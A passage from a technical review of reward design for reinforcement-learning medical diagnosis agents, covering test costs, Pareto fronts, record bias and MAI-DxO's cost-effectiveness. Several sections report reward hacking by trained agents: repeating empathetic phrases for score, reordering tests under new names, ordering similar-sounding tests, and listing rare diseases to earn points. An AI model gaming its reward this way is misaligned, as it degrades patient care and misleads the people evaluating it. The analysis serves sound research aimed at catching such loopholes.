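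The agent's average was much better than this limit. With 200 possible diseases, about 2.3 tests per patient came with a gain of 10 percentage points in accuracy. If the tests explain the whole gain, that is about 23 tests per extra correct diagnosis. But the break-even gain applies to the last test the agent adds to its list, which is usually the least useful. The average can therefore be good even if the last few tests on each list do almost nothing for the patient.

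Hyperband, the search method, tries many combinations of settings and gives more training to those that score well on a chosen measure. If that measure is accuracy, the search is unlikely to favor a high penalty per test, because an agent with a lower penalty can collect more information. No clinician decided that one diagnosis was worth 186 tests. Clinicians could have set that ratio first and left the search to tune the settings that affect only how well the agent learns.

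### What LA-CDM's scaled prices imply

Bani-Harouni and colleagues deliberately scaled the list prices of LA-CDM's tests, which add up to $9,890, so that the cost of ordering every test equals the reward for a correct diagnosis, m. A test's cost is then m × price / 9,890. The break-even gain also depends on the penalty for a wrong diagnosis, which the paper doesn't state, so the table shows three possibilities.

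| Test | Break-even gain if an error costs nothing | If it costs as much as a success earns | If it costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urinalysis | 0.5 points | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |
| Blood count | 0.7 points | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Comprehensive metabolic panel | 6.4 points | 3.2 points | 2.1 points |
| CT | 13.2 points | 6.6 points | 4.4 points |
| MRI | 49.2 points | 24.6 points | 16.4 points |

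In the middle column, the agent accepts $19,780 of tests at list price for one more correct diagnosis. An agent that is already 80% sure has no reason to order an MRI, because even a perfect scan could add only 20 percentage points. At 94%, it has no reason to order a CT scan either. These limits follow from the length of the test list, not from a judgement about patients, though they might be sensible for appendicitis. If the researchers added a $5,000 scan to the list, the break-even gain for CT would fall from 6.6 to 4.4 points. If the hospital doubled all its prices, the agent would behave as before but accept twice as many dollars per additional correct diagnosis.

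Bani-Harouni and colleagues conclude from the scaling that "it is always better to request more tests" if this helps the agent reach the correct diagnosis. That is true of a patient whose diagnosis the tests correct, because even an agent that orders every test scores zero when it is right, which beats any wrong diagnosis that carries a penalty. But the agent must decide before it knows which patients those are. Suppose an MRI would raise the chance of a right diagnosis from 80% to 90%, and the reward and penalty are both 1. Scanning 100 such patients would correct ten diagnoses, which adds 20 to the total score, but the scans' cost subtracts 49.2, so the agent scores better by skipping the scans and leaving the ten errors uncorrected.

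The training method can shift the trade-off further. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose every attempt at one patient reaches the right diagnosis, but half of them include an unnecessary urinalysis. The scores differ by only half a percent of the reward for a correct diagnosis, but after the division, the update discourages the urinalysis as strongly as it would discourage a wrong diagnosis made in half the attempts. The trained agent may therefore order a test only when it adds more accuracy than the reward weights require.

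A trained agent may also order tests that add less accuracy than the break-even gain, because training only approximates the behavior that the reward function favors. In another experiment, the researchers raised the cost of a blood count to 10, while every other test cost between 0 and 1. A correct diagnosis could never make up for that cost, so the ideal agent would order no blood counts. The retrained agent still ordered one for 2.5% of patients, down from 19.2%, and the share of patients it diagnosed correctly fell by about two percentage points.

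### Budgets and the Pareto front

A designer who doesn't want to choose how to weigh accuracy against test costs can instead set a budget and train the most accurate agent that stays within it. This suits a laboratory that can process only so many samples a day. The budget still implies a break-even gain, which is the accuracy added by the last test that fits within it. When patients are sicker, a fixed budget holds spending steady by requiring each test to add more accuracy, whereas a fixed weight lets spending rise.

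A limit on the average number of tests per patient works differently from a limit on each patient's tests. Suppose 80 of 100 patients need one test and 20 need six. An average budget of two tests per patient covers everyone. With a cap of two tests per patient, the 80 still get the one test they need, but the other 20 get only two of their six, and 80 tests in the overall budget go unused.

Another possibility is to train agents for many budgets and let the hospital choose. The Pareto front is the set of policies whose accuracy cannot be raised without more testing cost. Yu and colleagues set out to find the whole front in 2023. They measured accuracy with the F1 score because the conditions they studied were uncommon. Only 8.9% of the patients in their ferritin data had an abnormal level, so an agent that called everyone normal would be right 91.1% of the time. Its F1 score would be zero.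 The formula is

F1 = 2 × sick patients found / (patients called sick + patients who are sick)

Reinforcement learning can't maximise this directly. It adds up rewards patient by patient, and the effect of one more correct diagnosis on F1 depends on how the agent did with everyone else. Yu and colleagues found a way around the problem. F1 rises whenever the agent finds more sick patients or clears more healthy ones, so the best policy for any budget must also be the best for some fixed set of weights on three things:

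healthy patients cleared + λ × sick patients found − w × testing cost

The researchers trained agents for 190 pairs of weights, measured each agent's F1 score and cost, and kept the best agent at each level of spending. The weight λ is the number of false alarms considered as bad as one missed case, since clearing a healthy patient avoids a false alarm and finding a sick one avoids a miss.

Choosing by F1 therefore still involves an unstated judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Calling one more patient sick adds 1 to the denominator of the formula and, on average, twice the patient's probability of disease to the numerator. This raises F1 if that probability is more than half the current F1 score. At the ferritin agent's score of 0.624, the threshold is 31%, which is equivalent to counting a missed case as 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm. For predicting which patients with sepsis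 would die in hospital, the score was 0.562, which gives a ratio of 2.6. The second ratio is higher because those deaths were harder to predict, regardless of how much harm a missed case does.

| Task | Best model with all tests | Agent | The same two panels for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal ferritin | 0.627 for $290 | 0.624 for $62 | 0.585 for $74 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.494 for $591 | 0.495 for $97 | 0.434 for $98 |
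| Death in hospital from sepsis | 0.517 for $591 | 0.562 for $90 | 0.500 for $90 |

The agent matched or beat models that used every test, at between a sixth and a fifth of the cost. In the kidney and sepsis tasks, most of the saving came from skipping the arterial blood gas panel, which accounts for $473 of the $591. A rule never to order it would save 80% without any learning. The last column is better evidence that the agent adapts to the patient. It shows that when Yu and colleagues gave every patient the two panels the agent chose most often, the F1 score fell in all three tasks, at about the same cost or slightly more.

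Training with different weights can miss part of the front. Suppose one policy orders no tests and is right 80% of the time, another orders two and is right 85% of the time, and a third orders four and is right 92% of the time. If the reward deducts less than 3.5 points of accuracy per test, the four-test policy scores higher than the two-test one. If it deducts more than 2.5 points, the no-test policy scores higher than the two-test one. Every weight meets at least one of these conditions, so none selects the two-test policy. A hospital could be more accurate with the same average number of tests by giving a random half of its patients four tests and the other half none, which is right 86% of the time. But chance would then decide which of two identical patients gets tested, and few doctors would accept that for one percentage point of accuracy.

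### Separate scores for separate goals

Cost and benefit can also stay on separate scales. *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units* (Cheng, Prasad and Engelhardt, 2018) used data from 6,060 intensive-care admissions to train an agent that decides every hour whether to repeat four common blood tests. The program gives each decision four scores and never adds them together. One rewards testing when organ failure is worsening, another rewards testing just before a treatment, and a third rewards a result that differs from what a model predicted. The fourth is a penalty for the test's cost. This penalty shrinks with the time since the last test, from 0.85 after one hour to 0.37 after six hours and 0.02 after a day.

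During training, the program discards dominated actions, those that some alternative beats on all four scores. This needs no weights, but it rarely decides whether to order a test. Ordering usually does better on the three benefits and not ordering does better on cost, so neither dominates. Cheng and colleagues therefore added a rule that the agent orders a test only if ordering is at least as good as not ordering on every score. Because ordering a test always costs something, this rule would block almost every test, so they let ordering be worse on cost by up to a fixed tolerance. They then tuned the tolerance until the agent recommended about as many tests as the doctors in the training data had ordered.

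The tolerance therefore still sets a trade-off, and its value comes from the doctors' own habits, even though the paper opens by describing how much doctors overtest. A tolerance is also cruder than a weight, because a test passes or fails depending on whether its cost is under the limit, no matter how small or large its benefit is.

On the admissions held back for evaluation, the agent recommended 44% fewer white-cell counts and 27% fewer lactate tests than the doctors ordered. These reductions are surprising because the agent was tuned to match the doctors' totals, but the method of counting probably explains part of them. When the agent recommended the same test several hours in a row and the doctors ordered none in between, Cheng and colleagues counted only the first recommendation. They argue that this is fair because the agent made the later recommendations without the result that the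 first test would have produced. Even so, the figures don't show how many tests the agent would order if doctors followed its advice.

### A step limit instead of a test cost

The simplest way to avoid choosing a test cost is to set it to zero and limit the length of the episode. *Extracting Diagnosis Pathways from Electronic Health Records using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Muyama, Neuraz and Coulet, 2023) does this for anaemia, a shortage of healthy red blood cells with many possible causes. The agent earns 1 for a right diagnosis and loses 1 for a wrong one. It receives no penalty for ordering a new test, but if it repeats a test, it loses 1 and the episode ends. The episode also ends, without a penalty, if the agent reaches the step limit.

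The researchers generated 70,000 artificial patients from a diagnostic decision tree, with 17 items of information about each. Five of the items, such as copper and cholesterol, were irrelevant to the diagnosis. The best version of the agent was right 96.6% of the time and took an average of 4.6 steps, including the diagnosis, compared with 4.0 for the tree itself. So an agent can learn short workups without an explicit test cost.

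One reason is that the discount factor, again 0.99, acts as a small hidden penalty on each step. An agent that is 97% sure must raise its chance of being right by about half a percentage point to justify another step. But when the agent is more likely to be wrong than right, the discount rewards delay. With a 30% chance of being right, its expected score is −0.400 if it diagnoses now and −0.396 if it first orders a test that reveals nothing. Under the rules as written, it would do even better to let time run out without a diagnosis and score zero. The short workups suggest that this seldom happened in an artificial world where the tests nearly always settled the diagnosis. It could be a serious problem with real patients, whose results are often inconclusive.

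A year later, the group added a penalty for each test in *Step-by-Step Guidance to Differential Anemia Diagnosis with Real-World Data* (Muyama, Lu and colleagues, 2024). The agent chooses among 11 items and loses 1/22, or about 0.045, in reward for each one it requests. Before discounting, an item must raise the chance of a correct diagnosis by 2.3 percentage points to break even, so one more correct diagnosis offsets the penalty for 44 items. The penalty is the same for looking up the patient's sex as for measuring vitamin B12.

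The researchers trained this agent on artificial patients and then on some real patients' records from a Paris hospital, and tested it on others. It diagnosed 77.2% of the test patients correctly and took 3.2 steps on average, so it saw only about two items before deciding. A random forest, a conventional method, used all 11 items and diagnosed 86.8% correctly. The agent did better on the F1 score averaged over the types of anaemia (63.5% against 57.3%), a measure that gives rare types as much influence as common ones.

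The agent's short workups did better under the reward function. Its average score works out at about 0.44, compared with 0.24 for the random forest after the penalty for using every item. The forest used about 91 extra items for each additional correct diagnosis, while the weights allow only 44. But most of those items are measurements that a laboratory could make from the same blood sample, so many doctors would gladly request nine more per patient to diagnose one more patient in ten correctly.

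## Extra rewards and training records that favour the wrong tests

An agent can learn to order the wrong tests even when the designer has chosen sensible reward values for diagnoses and tests. It can often collect intermediate rewards, the extra points for steps along the way, without helping the patient. The patient records used in training can also skew its choices, because they determine which tests return a result and how common each disease appears to be.

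### A bonus for abnormal results

Abnormal results are often clues, so Chen and colleagues rewarded their 2019 agent for finding them. At the end of the episode, the agent earns 0.1915 for every symptom it has confirmed and every abnormal test result, even if its diagnosis is wrong. If q is the chance that a test comes back abnormal, the bonus alone, discounted by 1%, repays the test's cost of 0.0084 when

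0.99 × 0.1915 × q > 0.0084

which means when q is above 4.4%. The result doesn't have to affect the diagnosis at all.

Healthy people pass that threshold because laboratories call a result abnormal when it falls outside a reference interval. In *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry*, Timbrell (2024) explains that about 5% of people without disease have results outside it. Ordering all 36 tests for a healthy person would subtract 0.302 from the agent's reward and add an average of 0.341.

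The bonus also favours tests that confirm what is already known over tests that rule something out. If a patient has known diabetes, a blood sugar test will almost certainly be abnormal and earn the full bonus, even though it reveals nothing new. A normal result that rules out a heart attack earns no bonus. Under the 2019 weights, one abnormal result is worth as much as a 12-point rise in the chance of a correct diagnosis.

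With 200 possible diseases, the trained agent ordered only about 2.3 tests per patient, although this arithmetic predicts that it would order nearly all of them. It still found 92.8% of all the abnormal results in the simulated patients. It found 91.2% with 300 diseases and 73.7% with 400.

The same figures suggest that the agent was so selective because few of the tests it skipped would have been abnormal. With 200 diseases, it left about 34 tests per patient unordered. Even if every test it ordered was abnormal, it missed at most 0.18 abnormal results per patient, so at most about 0.5% of the unordered tests would have been abnormal. With 400 diseases, the limit is 2.3%. Both limits are below 4.4%, so the agent was right to skip those tests under its own reward function. Both are also well below the 5% of results that laboratories expect to be abnormal in healthy people. The simulated patients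 apparently had few of the chance abnormalities that real patients have, so the same bonus could lead to far more testing in a real clinic.

The number of abnormal results an agent finds is also a poor measure of how accurately it diagnoses. In *ClinVerse*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated hospital from 150,000 patient records and measured both. They adapted one language model in several ways and tested each version on 100 patients. One version found only 33% of the abnormal laboratory results, down from 48% for the original model, but named the right group of diseases slightly more often (29% against 26%). Another version found 57% of the abnormal results and named the right group 33% of the time. The differences in accuracy are small for 100 patients, but the first version shows that an agent can find far fewer abnormal results without diagnosing less accurately.

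Rewarding information has a similar weakness if the reward ignores cost. In *EvoClinician*, a language model grades each of the agent's actions after each case, and the program rewrites the agent's instructions based on those grades. When the grades covered only how much an action revealed, not whether a cheaper one would have been enough, average cost rose from 1,275 to 1,510 units and the diagnosis score fell from 59.8 to 58.6 out of 100. The number of turns hardly changed, so the agent was mostly choosing more expensive tests.

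A designer can use a bonus for abnormal results to help an agent learn without changing the objective. The program would add the bonus when the result arrives and subtract the same amount when the episode ends. Apart from a small effect of discounting, every policy would then receive the same total reward as it would without the bonus. Chen and colleagues added their bonus at the end of the episode and never subtracted it, so it changed which policy scores best.

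### Credit for matching the tests in the record

Another common idea is to reward the agent for ordering the tests that the patient's doctors ordered. *MedAction* explains the problem with this and tries an alternative. Its agent trains on 2,896 published case reports. A language model extracts the patient's initial symptoms and the documented tests from each report. The agent can order one test per turn, for up to eight turns, and states its current best diagnosis each time. A test that the report doesn't mention comes back as "unavailable".

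The simplest way to compare the agent's tests with the report's is an overlap score:

tests on both lists / tests on either list

The overlap score rewards an agent for ordering the tests listed in the report, whether or not they help with the diagnosis. Suppose a report lists ten tests, three of which settled the diagnosis. An agent that orders only those three scores 0.30. If it also orders four others from the report, it scores 0.70, even if the doctors used those four only to plan treatment. If it instead adds one sensible test that the report leaves out, its score falls from 0.30 to 3/11, or 0.27.

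*MedAction* instead looks at what happens to the agent's diagnosis after each result. It uses PrimeKG, a network that links related diseases, and counts the links between the agent's current diagnosis and the true one. A documented test earns credit only if this distance does not grow after the result comes back. The reward is

credited tests / tests on either list

up to a maximum of 0.4, on top of 1 for a correct final diagnosis. The table compares agents trained with each kind of test reward. MedAction-300-Hard is a set of 300 rare-disease cases.

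| Test reward | Accuracy, MedR-Bench | Accuracy, MedAction-300-Hard | Tests after which the diagnosis moved closer | Tests after which it moved away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 64% | Not given | Not given |
| Overlap with the report | 75% | 73% | 34.7% | 15.2% |
| Credit only if the diagnosis does not move away | 77% | 73% | 35.1% | 4.6% |

The agent was more accurate with either test reward than with the diagnosis reward alone, so matching the record is of some use as a guide. Under the new rule, the share of tests followed by a move away from the truth fell by more than two-thirds, but the share followed by a move closer hardly changed. The share followed by no change in distance rose from about 50% to 60%.

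These neutral tests still earn full credit. *MedAction* gives two reasons: an agent that is right from the start cannot get any closer to the correct diagnosis, and rewarding only progress might encourage an agent to keep changing its diagnosis. However, an agent can also satisfy this rule by sticking to its first diagnosis whatever the results show. Accuracy did not fall, so this behaviour is probably not the main explanation for the 4.6%, but the figure alone doesn't prove that the agent chose better tests.

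*MedAction*'s reward function also has no test cost. The reports list an average of 5.4 tests, so the first documented test typically adds about 0.18 to the reward, as much as an 18-percentage-point rise in the chance of a correct diagnosis. Only the cap limits this extra reward, and the agent reaches it after two or three credited tests. The researchers later priced the workups for 100 of the rare-disease cases using Medicare's fee schedules.

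| Agent | Turns per case | Cost of the first turn | Cost per case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model before training | 3.02 | $352 | $841 | 46% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 4.12 | $305 | $1,162 | 62% |
| *MedAction*'s trained agent | 4.14 | $264 | $1,011 | 70% |

The trained agent spent less per turn than either of the others, about $244 compared with roughly $280. It took more turns than the untrained model, so its cost per case was 20% higher. The extra cost was about $710 for each additional correct diagnosis, which many hospitals would consider a bargain. But the reward function doesn't weigh dollars against accuracy, so the agent wasn't trained to aim for that figure.

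Some variations did much worse. When the researchers gave partial credit for tests whose descriptions resembled those of the documented tests, the agent learned to order similar-sounding tests that served different medical purposes. Partial credit for similar diagnoses led it to settle quickly on the wrong disease in the right organ system. Without a small reward for varied choices, it also tended to order the same common panels for everyone. An agent in *Natural Language Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision-Making in Virtual Patient Simulations* similarly tended to work through a checklist. It took 75% of the clinically indicated actions and avoided more than 96% of the harmful ones, but favoured completeness over efficiency and was less safe with elderly patients.

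Rewards for good manners can go wrong in the same way. *Doctor-R1* (2025) scores an agent's questions on eight qualities, including empathy. Early in training, the agent repeated sympathetic statements that raised its empathy score but told the patient little. The researchers discovered this by reading about 50 high-scoring conversations a day. High-scoring conversations are useful to check because an agent that has found a loophole will usually score well.

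### Tests under another name

A reward function can count or charge for a test only if the program recognises it. Language-model agents write their requests in free text, so the program may count "CBC", "full blood count" and "complete blood count" as three different tests. During training, *MedAction*'s agent sometimes ordered the same test again under a new name. The researchers added a penalty with a weight of 0.02 for repetitive requests, as scored by a language model. This is small next to the 0.18 that a documented test can earn, so the program also needs to recognise repeats when it gives credit. It compares each request with the documented tests by exact name, then checks a list of synonyms, and finally uses a language model to judge whether any of the closest candidates is the same test.

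*EvoClinician*'s price table lists alternative names for each test. Its sample entries price a head CT without contrast at 1,200 units and a blood count at 15. Requests that match no entry incur a default charge. Without it, unlisted tests would be free. The charge applies even when the patient's file has no result for the test.

The default price creates another loophole if it is lower than the test's real price. The sample entry for the head CT includes "head ct noncontrast" and "ct brain wo contrast", but not "noncontrast CT of the brain". If the default were 50 units, the last wording would save the agent 1,150 units. The agent could still receive the result, because the language model that looks up results would recognise the request. *EvoClinician* doesn't report that its agent did this. A safer design would first match the request to a known test, then use that match for both the result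 and the charge. If no match exists, the default should be high enough that obscure wording never lowers the charge.

Agents can also combine tests in one order. In one of *EvoClinician*'s sample cases, the agent requested protein, albumin, globulin, cholesterol, triglycerides and melanin together as "cyst fluid analysis". Charging once is reasonable if one sample provides all six measurements. But the cyst was at the back of the patient's brain, and removing fluid from it normally takes a needle or an operation. A price that covers only the laboratory work would leave out nearly all of the burden on the patient.

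### Records that contain only what doctors ordered

The agent could request the cyst fluid because somebody had already collected it. In the same case, it asked for a neurological examination, which is quick, harmless and an obvious step for a patient with 18 years of dizziness. The file contained no such examination, so the reply was "not available". The grader marked the request as inefficient, and the program added a permanent instruction to order the imaging report first and not to request examinations "that are not recorded". The agent learned to skip a sensible examination because one patient's file lacked it.

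Hospital records produce the same effect on a larger scale. Bani-Harouni and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can learn only from the tests that doctors actually performed. It can learn that a test was unnecessary, but not that a test nobody ordered would have been better. They consider this acceptable because they want to make expert practice more efficient, not to invent new strategies. This aim is reasonable when doctors tested too much, but it doesn't help patients whose doctors overlooked the right test.

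Penalising an agent for requesting results that are missing from the training records pushes it further towards doctors' past habits. Peng and colleagues use such a penalty and describe these requests as clinically infeasible, but many are probably for feasible tests that the doctors chose not to order. Suppose 90% of one clinic's records for back pain include an MRI, compared with 30% at another clinic. If the penalty is 0.10 per missing result, the expected penalty for requesting an MRI is 0.01 at the first clinic and 0.07 at the second. The difference of 0.06 is larger than the 0.05 that Peng and colleagues deduct for ordering any test.

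The first clinic may order more MRIs because its doctors own the scanner. An agent trained on its records would learn the habit even without any price data, and giving every test the same cost would not prevent it. A reward for overlap with the record would make the problem worse by directly reinforcing copies of those orders. This is a serious limit on the 2019 argument for equal costs, because leaving hospital profit out of the reward function does not remove its influence from the data.

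Missing results can also reveal the diagnosis. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have gallbladder inflammation or appendicitis, and doctors ordered an ultrasound for 80% of patients with the first disease and 20% with the second. If the agent requests an ultrasound and the reply is "unavailable", the chance of gallbladder inflammation falls from 50% to 20%. If a result exists, the chance rises to 80% before the agent reads it. An agent could therefore be right 80% of the time by checking only which tests exist. In a clinic that can perform an ultrasound on anyone, this clue disappears and the agent's accuracy falls. Replying "normal" instead of "unavailable" doesn't solve the problem, because the agent then receives false reassurance about tests that nobody did.

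*MedAction*'s instructions for its earlier, smaller model nearly teach this clue outright. When a test is missing from the case report, the program gives equipment maintenance or a lack of specialist staff as the reason. The instructions then tell the model to consider other diagnoses because the test is missing. That is often good advice for a published case report, where the author mostly describes tests relevant to the true disease, but in a hospital a broken scanner is not evidence about what is wrong with the patient.

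Case reports are also tidier than real workups. In sequences reconstructed from the reports, every test returned an informative result. A model trained on these sequences learned the format of a diagnosis but got stuck when a test was unavailable. Models learned more from attempts that included dead ends.

### What simulated results can repair

Several groups now generate the missing results. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) trains a language model on health records to write the result of an examination, given the patient's condition and earlier results. A diagnosis agent then practises on these results. In *ClinVerse*, the program returns the recorded result if one exists and otherwise predicts it with a model called ClinLab. The agent can then try tests that the doctors never ordered, and it can no longer use missing results as clues to the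 diagnosis.

ClinLab's numerical predictions had a median error of 3.7% and a mean error of 19.5%, so most were close but some were far off. It recognised 76.9% of abnormal findings, compared with 69.0% for the best general-purpose model tested. An agent that ordered the right test would therefore receive a falsely normal result for nearly a quarter of abnormal findings, and might underestimate the test's usefulness.

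These error rates may also be too low for the tests that matter most here, the ones doctors did not order. Researchers can measure a prediction's error only against a real result, which exists only if a doctor ordered the test. Suppose 20% of heart-damage tests are abnormal among patients whose doctors ordered one. The rate among other patients is probably much lower, but the records contain no results for them. A generator can account for the patient's symptoms, but not for anything else the doctor noticed and did not write down.

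A more basic limit is that a generated result contains no new information about the patient. A result based only on information the agent already has cannot improve the diagnosis, and one based on the true disease may reveal it. For instance, when the file doesn't cover a question, *EvoClinician*'s simulated patient gives an answer that fits the true diagnosis. A real test might flag only 70% of patients with a disease, but a generator that writes a typical result for that disease could make the test look almost perfect. The agent would then order the test too often.

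Designers can reduce this problem by using published sensitivity and specificity figures. If a test has a sensitivity of 70%, the program would return a positive result for a patient with the disease 70% of the time, rather than whenever a positive result best fits the case description. This works for common tests with reliable figures, though the program must also represent how different tests' results are related.

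Simulated results cannot correct the recorded diagnosis either. If doctors missed a disease because they never tested for it, the record contains a different diagnosis. An agent that ordered the right test and found the disease would lose points because its diagnosis did not match the record.

### Patients whose diseases are too rare or too common

The agent also learns each disease's pretest probability from how common the disease is among the training patients. Chen and colleagues made every disease equally common in their 2019 simulation to avoid an imbalance in the data. This gives the agent enough practice with rare diseases but makes them seem far more likely than they are.

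Suppose 99 of every 100 patients with a certain complaint have disease A and one has disease B. A test for B is positive in 90% of patients with B and negative in 90% of patients with A.

| | Equal frequencies in training | Real frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of B before the test | 50% | 1% |
| Chance of B after a positive result | 90% | 8.3% |
| Accuracy without the test | 50% | 99% |
| Accuracy when following the result | 90% | 90% |

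In training, the test raises accuracy by 40 percentage points, so the agent learns to order it for everyone and follow the result. But in the clinic, the same policy lowers accuracy by nine points, and 11 of every 12 patients who test positive receive the wrong diagnosis. Testing the agent on more simulated patients would not reveal the fault if their diseases were also equally common, as in the 2019 study. Every patient in that study also had one of the listed diseases, so the agent never encountered a healthy patient.

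Real cases can distort disease frequencies too, because journals publish unusual cases. Both *MedAction* and *EvoClinician* rely on published reports. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes a model that added rare diseases to its list for every patient because this earned points. The paper attributes this to unusual cases in the training data. The model also gave descriptions so vague that they matched many diseases. The researchers now withhold credit when a diagnosis contradicts basic facts, such as the patient's sex, or fits most of the similar diseases that the original doctors considered and rejected.

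If designers know the real frequencies, they can correct the agent's probabilities by multiplying each one by

real frequency of the disease / its frequency in training

and rescaling the results so that they add up to 100%. In the example, this turns the 90% chance of disease B into the correct 8.3%. But by then the agent has already ordered the test. To correct the choice of tests as well, designers can multiply each training patient's whole score, including the test costs, by the same ratio. The agent still sees many patients with rare diseases, but each of them counts for less. The frequencies have to match the place where the agent will work, since a disease that is rare in a general practice may be common in a specialist clinic.

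## Measured accuracy and cost of trained agents

Researchers usually summarize a diagnosis agent by its accuracy and the average cost of the tests it orders. These two numbers alone are not enough to decide which agent is better when one is more accurate and another is cheaper. Some of the strongest current results come from MAI-DxO, Microsoft's panel of five simulated doctors. Microsoft did not train the panel with a reward function, but its results involve the same trade-off between accuracy and cost, so they are a useful example of how to interpret a trained agent's results.

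### How SDBench works

Nori and colleagues tested MAI-DxO on their Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), which they built from 304 consecutive case challenges published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. The journal chooses these cases because they are difficult and instructive. The agent starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to request everything else. In one case, it is told only that a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever and failing lungs, with shadows on his scans and an unusually high share of red cells in his blood.

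A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case file and answers these requests. It follows rules that doctors helped write, giving a result only when the agent names the test and refusing vague requests. Doctors reviewed 508 of its answers, including results it invented for tests missing from the file. They flagged eight as potentially problematic, but agreed after discussion that none had revealed the diagnosis.

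Another model, the judge, compares the agent's final diagnosis with the published one and grades it from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 counts as correct and means that the agent identified the main disease but missed a detail that would hardly change the treatment. Microsoft's doctors also graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judge's grade on five. In four of those, they thought the judge's grade was too strict.

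Each visit to the doctor costs $300, which covers the physical examination and any number of questions in a row. Ordering a test ends the visit. A language model converts each test into standard US billing codes, and the program looks up their prices in a list that a large American health system published in 2023.

Charging by the visit favours agents that ask all their questions before ordering tests. An agent that asks ten questions and then orders three tests is charged for one visit, while an agent that asks more questions after each test is charged for several. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), MAI-DxO asked more about patients' medical backgrounds before choosing tests. Asking first is often good practice, but per-visit pricing also makes it cheaper.

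Nori and colleagues ran the panel in five ways. In the first four, it answered immediately, asked questions without ordering tests, worked within a budget, or worked without one. In the fifth, the ensemble, several panels investigated the same case separately and a final panel chose among their diagnoses. The ensemble's cost includes every test any of its panels ordered, with duplicates counted once.

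### The doctors in the comparison

The first version of the study, a preprint from June 2025, compared the panel with 21 doctors from the United States and Britain. The doctors, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, had a median of 12 years' experience. They used the same chat interface as the agents and worked on the 56 most recent cases. Nori and colleagues set no limit on time or tests, but did not let the doctors use search engines or language models, because the published answers are online.

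On average, the doctors spent 12 minutes on each case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests. Their diagnoses were right 19.9% of the time, and the best doctor's were right 41%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the conditions were artificial because doctors can normally use textbooks and other resources.

A newer version of the study, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, partly addresses this objection. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that doctors were right 22% of the time without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources. The ban on references therefore explains some, but not most, of the gap between the doctors and the panel.

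The comparison still leaves out specialists, who would normally take over such difficult cases. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether researchers should compare an AI system with one doctor or with a whole hospital team. A generalist who can't name a rare tumour may still know which specialist to send the patient to, but SDBench does not score this ability.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

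The 2025 results in the table below use OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, and the 2026 results use GPT-5. The 2026 costs come from 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese commentary that cites the researchers' public manuscript.

| | 2025 accuracy | 2025 cost per case | 2026 accuracy | 2026 cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
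| Ensemble of panels | 85.5% | $7,184 | – | – |
| Same model without the panel | 78.6% | $7,850 | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| Doctors without references | 19.9% | $2,963 | 22% | – |
| Doctors with references | – | – | 36.1% | $4,725 |

In both years, the panel without a budget was more accurate than the same model working alone and spent much less. With GPT-5, the panel was 4.3 percentage points more accurate and spent almost $3,000 less per case. With o3, the saving was statistically significant, but the 3.3-point gain in accuracy was not.

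Two of the cases suggest how the panel saves money. In one, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain MRI and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser, ordered a test to confirm the answer and reached the right diagnosis for $795. In the other, GPT-5 ordered several tests for nerve disease in a patient who kept falling and had bleeding gums. Because the patient had had a gastric bypass and rarely ate fruit, the panel ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

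News reports differ in what they compare the panel's cost with. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that the panel costs half or even a third as much as doctors, while EconoTimes compares it with other systems. By the figures in the table, the panel with a budget costs 47% as much as doctors with references and 27% as much as GPT-5 alone.

The 2026 study also includes 325 emergency department cases. MAI-DxO was right in 80.3% of them, compared with 46.8% for doctors. The gap is smaller than on the journal cases, mainly because the doctors did better. These results are more relevant to everyday medicine, but a hospital would also need the price of each workup to know what MAI-DxO's accuracy would cost in its emergency department.

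### The cost of one more correct diagnosis

Health economists compare two options by dividing the extra cost by the extra benefit. For diagnosis agents, the calculation is

extra cost per extra correct diagnosis = (cost of B − cost of A) / (accuracy of B − accuracy of A)

where B is the more expensive agent and both accuracies are written as fractions. In the 2025 results, moving from the panel with a budget to the ensemble costs

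($7,184 − $2,397) / (0.855 − 0.799) = $4,787 / 0.056 ≈ $85,000

for each additional correct diagnosis. Over 100 patients, the ensemble spends about $479,000 more and gets between five and six more diagnoses right.

A simple average obscures this because it spreads the ensemble's cost over every correct diagnosis, including those the cheaper panel would also have made. Dividing the ensemble's cost by its accuracy gives about $8,400 per correct diagnosis, which seems far more reasonable than $85,000.

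Comparing an agent with the wrong alternative can be just as misleading. In the 2026 results, the panel without a budget costs $705 more per case than doctors with references and is 47.1 percentage points more accurate, so each extra correct diagnosis costs only about $1,500. However, a hospital that can buy this panel can also buy the panel with a budget, which is nearly as accurate and costs less than half as much. Compared with that version, each extra correct diagnosis costs

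($5,430 − $2,241) / (0.832 − 0.809) = $3,189 / 0.023 ≈ $139,000

To avoid this mistake, a reader can list the options from cheapest to most expensive, cross out any that is both more expensive and less accurate than another, and compare each remaining option with the one before it. In the 2026 results, this eliminates GPT-5 used alone and the doctors with references.

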